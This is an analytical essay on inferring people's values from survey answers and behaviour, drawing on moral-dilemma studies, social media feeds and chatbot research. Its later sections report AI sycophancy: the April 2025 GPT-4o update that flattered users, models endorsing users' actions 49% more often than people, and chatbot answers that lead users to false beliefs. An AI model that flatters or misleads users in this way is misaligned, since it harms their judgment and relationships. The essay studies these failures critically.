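Suppose people give the same answer on 85% of questions when asked twice. Suppose also that each person has a real view on every question, and that any answer has the same independent chance, e, of misreporting it. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.85

which gives e ≈ 0.08. Although 15% of the answers change, each one is wrong only about 8% of the time, because either answer in a mismatched pair could be the wrong one.

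The harm from wrong answers depends on how a developer uses the data. Noothigattu's model of each Moral Machine visitor relied on about 14 choices. With an 8% error rate, about one of those choices would be wrong on average, and roughly 70% of visitors would have at least one wrong answer.

Pooling many people's answers helps but doesn't remove the error. If 90% of people really want to spare a child over an adult, and 8% of answers are reversed by mistake, a single round of answers will show about 84% (0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08). The Bradley–Terry gap between child and adult then falls from 2.20 to about 1.63, so the model underestimates how widely people share the preference. Independent errors pull every percentage toward 50 but never past it, so with enough participants the majority stays on the same side.

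Errors in people's answers also make a model harder to test. A model that had learned everyone's real views perfectly would match only 92% of their new answers, and a developer who kept adjusting it to match more of its training answers would be teaching it people's mistakes. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate from 8% to about 2%.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because errors in the kidney studies were concentrated on close calls. An average of 8% could mean 1% on easy cases and 20% on hard ones. A developer can't drop the hard cases, because they show where a person's judgment changes. Asking again also doesn't correct a mistake that people repeat, so a visitor who misreads the same drawing every time will look perfectly stable.

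### Telling a change of mind from noise

Some people change their answers because they have reconsidered, and a developer would not want to average those changes away. Asking the same questions a third time can help detect them. If a person has changed her mind, her third answer should usually match her second. If her answers vary at random around a fixed view and the first two differ, the third is equally likely to match either one.

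Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of their participants a third time. People who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again (odds ratio 4.94). The researchers conclude that the changes did not generally last and were mostly not the result of reasoning. But the higher odds do not show that most of these people switched back, and some changes may have lasted. About 12% of all ratings crossed the midpoint between the second and third rounds, which, combined with the odds ratio, implies that roughly a third of the earlier switchers switched again. If the ratings were pure noise, about half would have. The one-third estimate is rough because the odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas.

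Their other evidence is stronger. Only 16% of participants said thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them, and those people accounted for 19% of the switches between the first two rounds. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to switch. Many people in the shock experiment did switch for a reason, but they had just seen somebody get hurt, and nothing comparable happened between these questionnaires.

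In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two kinds of change with a larger kidney study. They analyzed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, again with 60 pairs of patients per session and six repeated pairs. They measured *response stability* as the share of times a person gave their most common answer to a repeated pair. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

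*Model stability* is meant to capture a change in how somebody decides. The researchers fit a separate statistical model to each session's 60 answers, have the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs, and calculate

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.6. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

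Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median of each measure:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, after starting with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed their weights a lot |

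The last row does not show that 153 people changed their moral views, because splitting at the median labels about half of the participants unstable however steady they are. A model fitted to only 60 answers will also vary by chance. Boerstler's team checked for this by simulating a chooser who followed one fixed rule without slips. Models fitted to different sessions of that chooser agreed on 89% of possible pairs, compared with 80% for models of the same real person and 73% for models of two different people. So over half of the apparent change in real people's models could arise without any change in how they decide, and random slips would explain some of the rest.

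The timing of the disagreements is better evidence of real change. In Keswani's data, the models for two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, and pure noise would not produce that pattern. The correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 people in the last row, a model trained on one session also predicted later answers less accurately as more time passed, and this trend was significant for three of the four training sessions. Some people's views, or at least their ways of deciding, probably change within two weeks.

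The same models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The answers used to test a model are as noisy as the answers used to train it, so this gap doesn't mean the models misrepresented those people's values by 16 points.

A developer's response should depend on why people's answers changed. If people have reconsidered, later answers should count for more, and the model will need retraining from time to time. If the changes are noise, all the answers should count equally, and the developer should use a training method that tolerates errors. If a person is indifferent, the model should record a tie instead of a slight preference.

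Choices alone often can't show why a person's judgments changed. Suppose a participant weighs eight facts about each patient on the first day and only two by the last. She may have worked out what matters to her, in which case the model should follow her later answers. Or she may have been tired of the task, in which case the earlier ones are better. Keswani and colleagues see this as a basic limit of learning from choices and want researchers to collect people's reasons as well. Here, researchers could show her both sets of answers and ask which she stands by.

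### Patterns that hold across countries

Differences between countries raise a similar problem, because a gap between two averages can reflect different values or different errors. Awad and colleagues compared the Moral Machine results from 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each. They standardized each country's nine preferences and grouped countries with similar profiles, which produced three large clusters.

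The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, had much weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of high status. Those two preferences were stronger in the Southern cluster, which covers Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The Southern cluster also had stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters favored pedestrians over passengers, and legal crossers over jaywalkers, to about the same extent.

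Standardized scores show how far a country is from the average country, not which choice its people favor, so people often misread differences in these scores as opposite values. Suppose the effect of being young averages 0.50 across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A country with an effect of 0.40 gets a score of −2. On a chart, that looks like hostility to the young, but participants from that country still spare the young about 70% of the time.

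The profiles seem to reflect other differences between the countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States on the World Values Survey, the more its Moral Machine answers differed too (a correlation of 0.49). Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and visitors from countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to status. However, people in Pakistan who find and use a viral website that began in English may be less typical of their country than people in Canada who do so.

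The Moral Machine site also offered three classic trolley problems. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analyzed 70,000 people's answers, with at least 200 people from each country. In all three cases, one death would save five workers:

| Case | How the one person dies | Average support for the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley is diverted onto a side track and hits a worker there | 81% |
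| Loop | The trolley is diverted onto a track where a worker's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Somebody pushes a large man into the trolley's path | 51% |

Support followed this order in all 42 countries, although the levels varied. Americans were among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice one person, while Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing in Asia. Many earlier studies compared only these countries, so they probably exaggerated the difference between East and West.

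Support for the sacrifice was also higher in countries with more *relational mobility*, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. For the switch case, the correlation across 23 countries was 0.67. Awad and colleagues suggest that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, so endorsing one may be too risky where friends are hard to replace. This pressure might change what people believe, or only what they are willing to say. A developer would want to know which, since only a change in belief is a difference in moral views.

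*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) examined social pressure more directly by asking English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act and how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. Both groups rated their own likelihood of acting lower than the approval they expected from others, and the gap was larger among the Chinese participants. Jiang and Harvey infer that the Chinese participants were more influenced by others' opinions. It seems at least as natural to infer that they were less influenced, because people who simply followed others' opinions would act about as often as they expected approval.

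*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) tested why people object to the footbridge case, with 27,502 participants in 45 countries. One possible reason is *personal force*, meaning the person acting has to use their own strength against the victim. Participants in all three regions studied found a sacrifice less acceptable when it required personal force. In the trolley version, the difference on a nine-point scale was 0.85 points in Eastern countries, 1.10 in Southern ones and 0.59 in Western ones.

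An earlier American study had found that personal force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. Bago's team found strong evidence for this in Western countries but inconclusive evidence elsewhere. The smaller samples outside the West may explain the difference, since the test included 2,971 Western participants but only 690 Southern and 323 Eastern ones. When the researchers added back people who already knew the trolley problem, the Southern evidence also became strong, but the Eastern evidence remained inconclusive.

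The main analysis left out 80.6% of participants, mostly because they already knew the problem. More importantly for comparisons between cultures, the researchers excluded 19% of Eastern participants for confusion, compared with 12% of Southern and 9% of Western ones. If confusion is more common in one region, some of the confused answers the researchers miss will look like a cultural difference.

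Online studies also miss people who are not online. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, indigenous participants from a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favor the greater good over a moral rule. "Universal" in these studies therefore means that a pattern appeared in every country or region sampled, mostly among people who answer online questionnaires.

### Lost wallets in 40 countries

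These answers don't show how people in different countries behave. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested honesty with more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets*, a research assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, museum, hotel, police station or similar place, said they had found it on the street, and asked the employee to take care of it. The researchers then waited to see whether anyone contacted the owner.

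Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with a modest amount, according to Silicon Canals. An outside researcher told Scientific American that the same pattern appeared in 38 of the 40 countries. As with the trolley problems, the direction of the effect was nearly universal, but the overall level (here, of honesty) varied far more. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, lists Switzerland and Norway as the most honest countries in the study and China and Morocco as the least.

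Cohn and colleagues also found that neither ordinary people nor professional economists predicted that more money would lead to more returns. People can therefore misjudge even the direction of an effect on others' behavior. Survey questions such as "Can most people be trusted?" call for caution because they measure respondents' beliefs about other people, not their own values.

Researchers can test whether surveys predict conduct equally well everywhere by comparing each country's survey answers with how often employees there contacted the owners of lost wallets. Suppose 80% of people surveyed in each of three countries say they would contact the owner, and employees do so for 70%, 65% and 30% of the wallets. The survey overstates honesty by 10 to 15 percentage points in two countries and by 50 in the third, so no single correction would work for all three. A strong correlation across 40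 countries would not rule this out, because a survey can rank most countries correctly and still be badly wrong about a few. Nor would it show whether individuals do what they say they would, since the employees who received the wallets are not the people who answered the survey.

The wallet study also has a measurement problem, because the researchers counted emails to the owner, not returned wallets. In a country where employees seldom email strangers, an honest receptionist might put the wallet in a drawer and wait for someone to ask for it, and the researchers would record her as having done nothing. So if a country's survey answers and wallet results disagree, we can't assume that the survey is wrong.

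### Which differences a developer should keep

A behavior specification should not treat errors as cultural values, and repeated questions offer a way to correct for some of them. Suppose 77% of participants in one country and 68% in another say that a car should swerve to save more lives. The researchers ask everybody again and find that 90.5% of the answers in the first country agree, but only 68% in the second. By the earlier formula, the error rates are 5% and 20%. If p is the share of people who really hold the view, then

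observed share = e + (1 − 2e) × p

which gives (0.77 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.80 in the first country and (0.68 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.80 in the second. The nine-point gap between the countries was entirely noise. If both countries had agreed with themselves equally often, the gap would have been real or would have had some other cause, such as a poor translation.

Repeating a survey cannot reveal a poor translation, because people will misunderstand it the same way each time. Researchers could check for this by randomly giving respondents in each country one of two independent translations. Sampling from the whole population would reduce self-selection bias, and comparing anonymous answers with answers given to an interviewer would show how much people hold back. If a difference between countries remains after these checks, it is probably a real disagreement.

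Some real disagreements are reasonable responses to local conditions. Where crossings are rare and signals often fail, people have good reason not to blame pedestrians who cross illegally, and a car designed for those streets should take that into account. The stronger preference for high-status people in unequal countries is harder to defend. Awad and colleagues suggest that it may come from regular encounters with inequality. That would make it stable and easy to measure, but it wouldn't be a reason to build the preference into a car. The Moral Machine's sliders offer a partial check. Visitors overall most often set the status slider to equal treatment, and a developer could see whether the same is true within each of the more unequal countries. If it is, people there have already rejected the preference.

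People in Japan and Mexico may still disagree about sparing the young after researchers have corrected for noise, translation and sampling, and after each side has heard the other's reasons. If so, a company that sells the same car in both countries will need either two settings or a moral argument for using one.

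## When actions contradict stated values, which is the mistake?

Ethics professors have had more time than most people to decide what they think is right, so when their conduct doesn't match their values, it probably isn't because they judged hastily. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields at universities in five American states. Participants rated acts, including regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork, from 1 (very morally bad) to 9 (very morally good), and then answered questions about their own behavior.

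| | Rated it morally bad | Ate it at their last evening meal | Ate none in a typical week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% | 27% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% | 13% |

The ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. Even if every ethicist who ate no meat also condemned eating it, more than half of those who condemned it must have eaten some in a typical week. Someone who eats one burger a week might not count that as eating meat "regularly". But 27% of the ethicists who condemned eating meat had eaten it at their last evening meal, which would be unlikely if they all ate it only rarely.

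Their opinions still made a difference, since 52% of the ethicists who did not condemn meat had eaten it at that meal.

### Three explanations for the same dinner

Suppose one of these ethicists has an AI assistant that orders his dinner. He has told it that eating meat is wrong, but his past orders are mostly steak.

He may suffer from *weakness of will*, meaning he believes what he said but gives in when he is hungry. Schwitzgebel's 2013 blog post *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* quotes Cohen, a former ethics columnist, who said that thinking about ethics all day had made him "acutely aware" of his own failings, which he found demoralizing. If the ethicist is like Cohen, his orders are lapses, and the assistant would serve him better by suggesting lentils in the afternoon, before he gets hungry.

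He may have been insincere. Perhaps his colleagues disapprove of meat and he said what they would expect to hear, or perhaps he said what he would like to believe about himself. In that case the assistant should ignore the statement and order the steak.

Or he may sincerely think that eating meat is wrong, but only slightly, and care more about taste or about sharing a meal with his family. Then his statement and his orders both accurately reflect his values. The assistant needs to learn how much he would give up to avoid meat. He might switch to a meatless dish that he likes nearly as much, but not to one he dislikes.

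The survey offers some support for this third explanation. The ethicists' average rating was 4.0, only one point below neutral, and a mild objection is easy to outweigh. Twelve participants across the three groups gave meat the worst possible rating, and none of them had eaten it at their last evening meal. If they had been as likely to eat it as everyone else who condemned it, the chance that none of them did would be about 2%. But people may also find it easier to resist temptation when their convictions are strong, so these results fit weakness of will too.

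Arguments can change what people eat, at least a little. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* describes a study in which students attended a class on the ethics of eating animals. The share of their meal spending that went to meat fell from 52% to 45%, with no sign of a rebound during the two months of monitoring. So their earlier purchases did not entirely reflect a settled weighing of reasons. We can't tell whether the class helped them act on values they already had or gave them new ones.

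### Hostile posts on Twitter and X

Social media companies face the same problem as the ethicist's assistant, but with millions of people at once, and they have mostly relied on behavior. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the results of this approach with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users let the researchers collect the first ten tweets that the site's ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

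The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more partisan hostility (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the latest ones overall (0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (0.18). That second gap is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, users would prefer an unranked political tweet to a ranked one about 55 times in 100. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so people's use of the site favored the ranking even though they said they wanted its political tweets less.

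The researchers also built a feed from stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted out of roughly 20. It contained less anger and partisan hostility, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Users may have had few civil ones to choose from, since about half of the original tweets came from the ranking.

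This makes insincerity a less likely explanation for the gap on Twitter. People who only wanted to sound respectable would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents too. It also shows that following stated preferences can give people a feed that mostly agrees with them. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of those without partisan hostility. This greatly reduced hostility without adding more one-sided content. The improvement came from a norm the researchers chose, because users had rated the tied tweets equally.

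Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, compared X users' feeds with their broader values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), they recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and had them complete a standard survey of 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Posts from accounts the users followed reflected their stated values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values.

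Epstein told 404 Media that the conflict showed up when people replied to posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to weight them heavily. A user who valued tolerance might argue with an intolerant post and then get more posts like it.

None of the three explanations fits this user well. She meant what she said in the survey, and arguing with the post may have been a way of acting on it. The platform made the mistake when it took her reply as a sign that she wanted more such posts. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both kinds of engagement as a desire for more. Designers should check that they have understood a person's action before asking whether the action or the person's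 values are mistaken.

The study was observational, so it cannot show that replies caused the mismatch. The mismatch was stronger for Democrats, and Epstein said X might carry more right-wing content. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed in a post quoted by 404 Media that angry replies had been bringing people more of the content that angered them. He said X later gave replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, which cut such content by an order of magnitude. If that is right, X greatly reduced the problem by interpreting the same behavior differently, without asking anyone about their values.

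### The two-selves model

Some behavior does seem to be a failure of self-control. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have modeled what happens when a platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement. They treat each user as two selves. One acts on impulse and keeps scrolling whenever the next post is tempting enough. The other plans ahead and considers whether the time is well spent, but it decides only when the impulsive self isn't tempted.

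In a simplified example, Marta opens an app to read a message from her sister, which is worth 12 points to her planning self. Everything after the message is worth nothing, and each item, including the message, takes a minute that she values at 1 point. After each item, there is a probability q that the next one tempts her to continue. If it doesn't, her planning self closes the app, so she spends 1/(1 − q) minutes on average.

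| Chance that the next item tempts her | Average minutes per visit | Value to her planning self |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| 80% | 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| 90% | 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| 95% | 20 | 12 − 20 = −8 |

As the filler gets more tempting, Marta's visits get longer and do her less good. A company that measured minutes would conclude that each change improved the app. At 95%, her engagement would reach 20 minutes, but her planning self would expect every visit to be a loss, so she would delete the app once she understood this.

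Time spent also isn't enough to tell this app from a good one. If the app instead showed her ten posts worth 3 points each and then ended, she would still stay for ten minutes, but the visit would be worth 20 points instead of 2. Milli and colleagues describe the model as a way for platforms to check whether they are catering to impulse without providing anything that users value on reflection.

The model assumes that the planning self is right, but some economists would trust the choice made in the moment instead. The model explains how behavior could mislead a company that wanted to help its users. It doesn't prove that any particular user is weak-willed, since someone who spends ten minutes a day on gossip may have decided that she likes it.

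### Flattery in ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery) in check.

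Before the launch, some testers noticed that the model seemed slightly "off," according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the incident. But users in trials rated it well, and OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it after complaints. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

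A thumbs-up is a statement of approval, though people could easily describe this case as a failure of revealed preferences. Clicking it takes a second and the user gives up nothing, so it is more like Marta's answer to the pollster than like her driving. The complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw the update were also statements, so OpenAI had to choose between two things that users had said, one during a conversation and the other after they had seen more of the model's behavior.

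### Advice that makes people less willing to apologize

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how common such flattery is and how it affects people. Across 11 AI models, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one case, described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was fine to have left their trash hanging on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top answer on Reddit said that visitors are supposed to take their trash home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the missing cans unfortunate.

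The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a version that took their side, and the rest got one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those with the flattering version ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

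These experiments had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues say they left it out because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with their friends. In the real conflicts, the chatbot had only the participant's account, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

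Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective," "fair" or "honest." This suggests that they wanted honest advice and thought they were getting it. If so, their high ratings came from a false belief, not from weak will or insincerity. A developer could test this by telling users that the chatbot takes everyone's side and asking them to rate it again. Telling people only that a machine wrote the advice made them trust it less, but the advice influenced them just as much.

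### Ratings before and after people act

The best evidence on how people feel later comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that were potentially *disempowering*, meaning they could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions against their values. For example, Claude might tell a user that a few coincidences confirm her ex is stalking her, call her partner "toxic," or write her breakup message word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations.

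The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Potentially disempowering conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average for all three kinds of risk. But the share was below average when there were signs that users had already adopted Claude's value judgments or acted on its advice. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition."

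The study compared different conversations, probably with different people, rather than following anyone from approval to regret. It therefore can't show that people like this kind of help until they see the results, though that may be true. The drop is also partly a result of the method, because the study often relied on expressed regret to identify users who had acted against their values, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up.

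In a more worrying exception, users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Some had ended relationships or lost money, and most expressed no regret. A developer who waits for these users to change their ratings may never see them do so.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to Claude. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best one. Its picks were disempowering about as often as the responses in general, so the reward model didn't favor such answers, as users appeared to, but it didn't penalize them either.

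The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings could also reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. A tired parent who asks Claude to write a difficult email may value having it done more than having it sound like her. Her wish to sound like herself would then be outweighed, and she would have nothing to regret.

### Later behavior as revealed preference

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that the platforms stopped observing users too soon. People also reveal preferences when they mute an account, delete an app or go back to asking a friend for advice. These choices often take more effort than a click, and people have more time to think about them. Milli and colleagues mention a recommendation system that Agarwal and colleagues designed on this principle. It uses the timing of people's return visits to estimate whether its recommendations match their reflective preferences.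 A similar system might have detected that Marta was about to quit.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks engagement is all that behavior can reveal, but it helps designers less. Quitting comes late, and it doesn't show which posts or answers were at fault. Staying is ambiguous too. Twitter users could switch to an unranked feed, but many people keep the default setting. Cheng's participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them, so a system that counted return visits would probably have rewarded it. Regret isn't always a revealed preference either. Someone who types "it wasn't me" into a chat window is stating a preference, and she would reveal one only by writing her next message herself.

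The defenders have better evidence for their claim that stated values can be self-flattering. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent the professors in their study up to three emails that appeared to come from students. Of the 122 who received all three and claimed to answer every student email, only 31% answered all three, though some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognized. Across all the professors, the correlation between claimed and actual response rates was only 0.14. Some also seem to have understated how much meat they ate. Among those who reported eating meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before. If their reports were accurate, that figure should have been at most 14%, even if they ate meat only at dinner.

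Strictly speaking, these professors misreported their conduct, not their values. A professor can sincerely believe that ignoring students is wrong and still overestimate how often she answers their emails. But people who exaggerate how well they behave may well exaggerate how much they care. A developer who trusts every stated value will build an AI suited to the people its users wish they were. Some users would welcome that, as Cohen might have, and others would stop using it.

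### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different choice once people know the alternatives, so a company could test them by letting people try two versions of a chatbot, one that takes the user's side and one that is candid. Participants would first say which kind of advice they value. They would then use each version for a month, in random order, knowing which was which.

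For the next three months, participants would choose between the two versions. In randomly chosen weeks, they would have to pick a version a week ahead and keep it. In other weeks, they could switch at any moment, even during an argument with their partner. In some weeks, the company would also offer a third version, as candid as the second but as warm and pleasant as the first. Finally, participants would reread some of their conversations and say which choices they stood by.

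For someone who says she values candor but often uses the flattering version, the three explanations predict the following:

| If the explanation is | Choosing a week ahead | Choosing in the moment | When candor is just as pleasant | Looking back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | Candid | Flattering | Candid | Regrets switching |
| Insincere statement | Flattering | Flattering | No clear preference | Satisfied |
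| Outweighed value | Flattering | Flattering | Candid | Satisfied |

Real people would be less consistent than this. Some would want candor about money and comfort about a breakup, so the company should analyze different topics separately. But unlike a survey answer or a click, the binding choice would have people act on their considered view when nothing tempted them to do otherwise. If most participants chose candor in advance and flattery in the moment, developers would have good reason to trust the stated value.

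A trial of this kind is feasible. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 X users to seven weeks of either the algorithmic feed or a feed of accounts they followed. The hardest problem is that months of flattery could change what people think good advice is, just as turning on the algorithm shifted users' political views. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that this shift persisted after users went back to a chronological feed.

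The company could check for this by having two more groups each use only one version, flattering or candid, for the whole period before choosing. If each group came to prefer the version it had used, neither group's later choices would show what participants had wanted all along, and the company would have to decide which preferences it was willing to create.

The researchers should also ask the friends and partners whom participants argued with whether they have made up, provided both sides agree to the contact. A user may stay happy with a flattering chatbot for years while her sister is still waiting for an apology.

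## Do people want machines to act as they would themselves?

A carmaker could know exactly how Marta drives, including which of her choices she regrets, and still not know how she wants a self-driving car to drive. She may expect more of a machine than of herself, because reflexes can excuse a human driver's bad choice but not software's. She may also want every other car to follow a rule that she would not accept in her own.

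### One car for the public and another for the family

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), who later helped build the Moral Machine, looked for this second kind of conflict in six online surveys of Americans, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the most moral way to program cars from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize deaths), with a median of 85. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

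In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. They approved of the sacrifice less when the other passenger was a relative, though their average rating stayed above the midpoint. They were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice them and the relative (a median likelihood of 19 on a 100-point scale) than one that protected its passengers (50). In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several programs. They gave the program that killed its own passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

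Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring all cars to minimize deaths. In the fifth survey, 376 people rated their agreement with legally enforcing sacrifices to minimize deaths, and the average was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying a car without such a regulation and 21 for buying one with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose that in every unavoidable crash, a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and that everyone rides and walks equally often. Each year, one person in a million is the passenger in such a crash and ten in a million are the pedestrians. Marta's yearly risk of dying, in chances per million, then depends on her own car and on everyone else's:

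| | Other cars minimize deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's car minimizes deaths | 1 | 11 |
| Marta's car protects its passenger | 0 | 10 |

Marta lowers her risk by one in a million if she buys the protective car, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys it, everyone's risk is ten in a million instead of one.

So even a real purchase would not show which rule Marta wants for all cars. She would buy the protective car if she cared only about herself. But she might also buy it even if she would vote to ban such cars, because her own purchase hardly affects what other cars do.

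The model does not explain why participants disliked the law. The law would cut Marta's risk from ten in a million to one in a million, so she ought to welcome it. Perhaps participants pictured themselves as passengers and forgot that they are also pedestrians. Or they may have admired the sacrifice but thought a government should not demand it, much as people admire someone who gives a kidney to a stranger but would oppose a law requiring it.

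Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a law could lead to more deaths by putting people off self-driving cars. In the model, the law saves nine people per million each year. If self-driving cars would also prevent 50 ordinary road deaths per million each year, delaying their adoption by one year would lead to more deaths than the law prevents in five.

This worry rests on the buying figures, which record only what participants said they would buy. The participants earned 25 cents whatever they answered, and none of them was buying a car. People often misjudge what they would pay for, and someone who has just imagined her child dying in a crash may give little thought to how rare such crashes are. In a showroom, she might care more about the price. Bonnefon and colleagues also caution that participants gave these opinions when the public issue was very new, and that the opinions may not last.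 Their surveys are good evidence that what people say is right conflicts with what they say they want to own, but the surveys did not measure behavior.

A developer whose AI agent makes decisions for its owner has to take a side in this conflict. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one version of GPT-4o to pursue its own interest and another to weigh what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions endorsed saving more lives, but the self-interested one became less willing to buy a car that did so when family members were at risk, as Bonnefon's participants had. The other version gave the same answer whoever was in the car. The original GPT-4o consistently put others first, which would benefit pedestrians more than an owner who wanted it to buy the car she would choose herself.

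### Whether people hold machines to other standards

In these surveys, Marta wanted her own car to act differently from other people's. She may also want a car to act differently from a human driver in the same situation, because a machine's role could bring its own duties, just as a doctor has duties that a passerby lacks.

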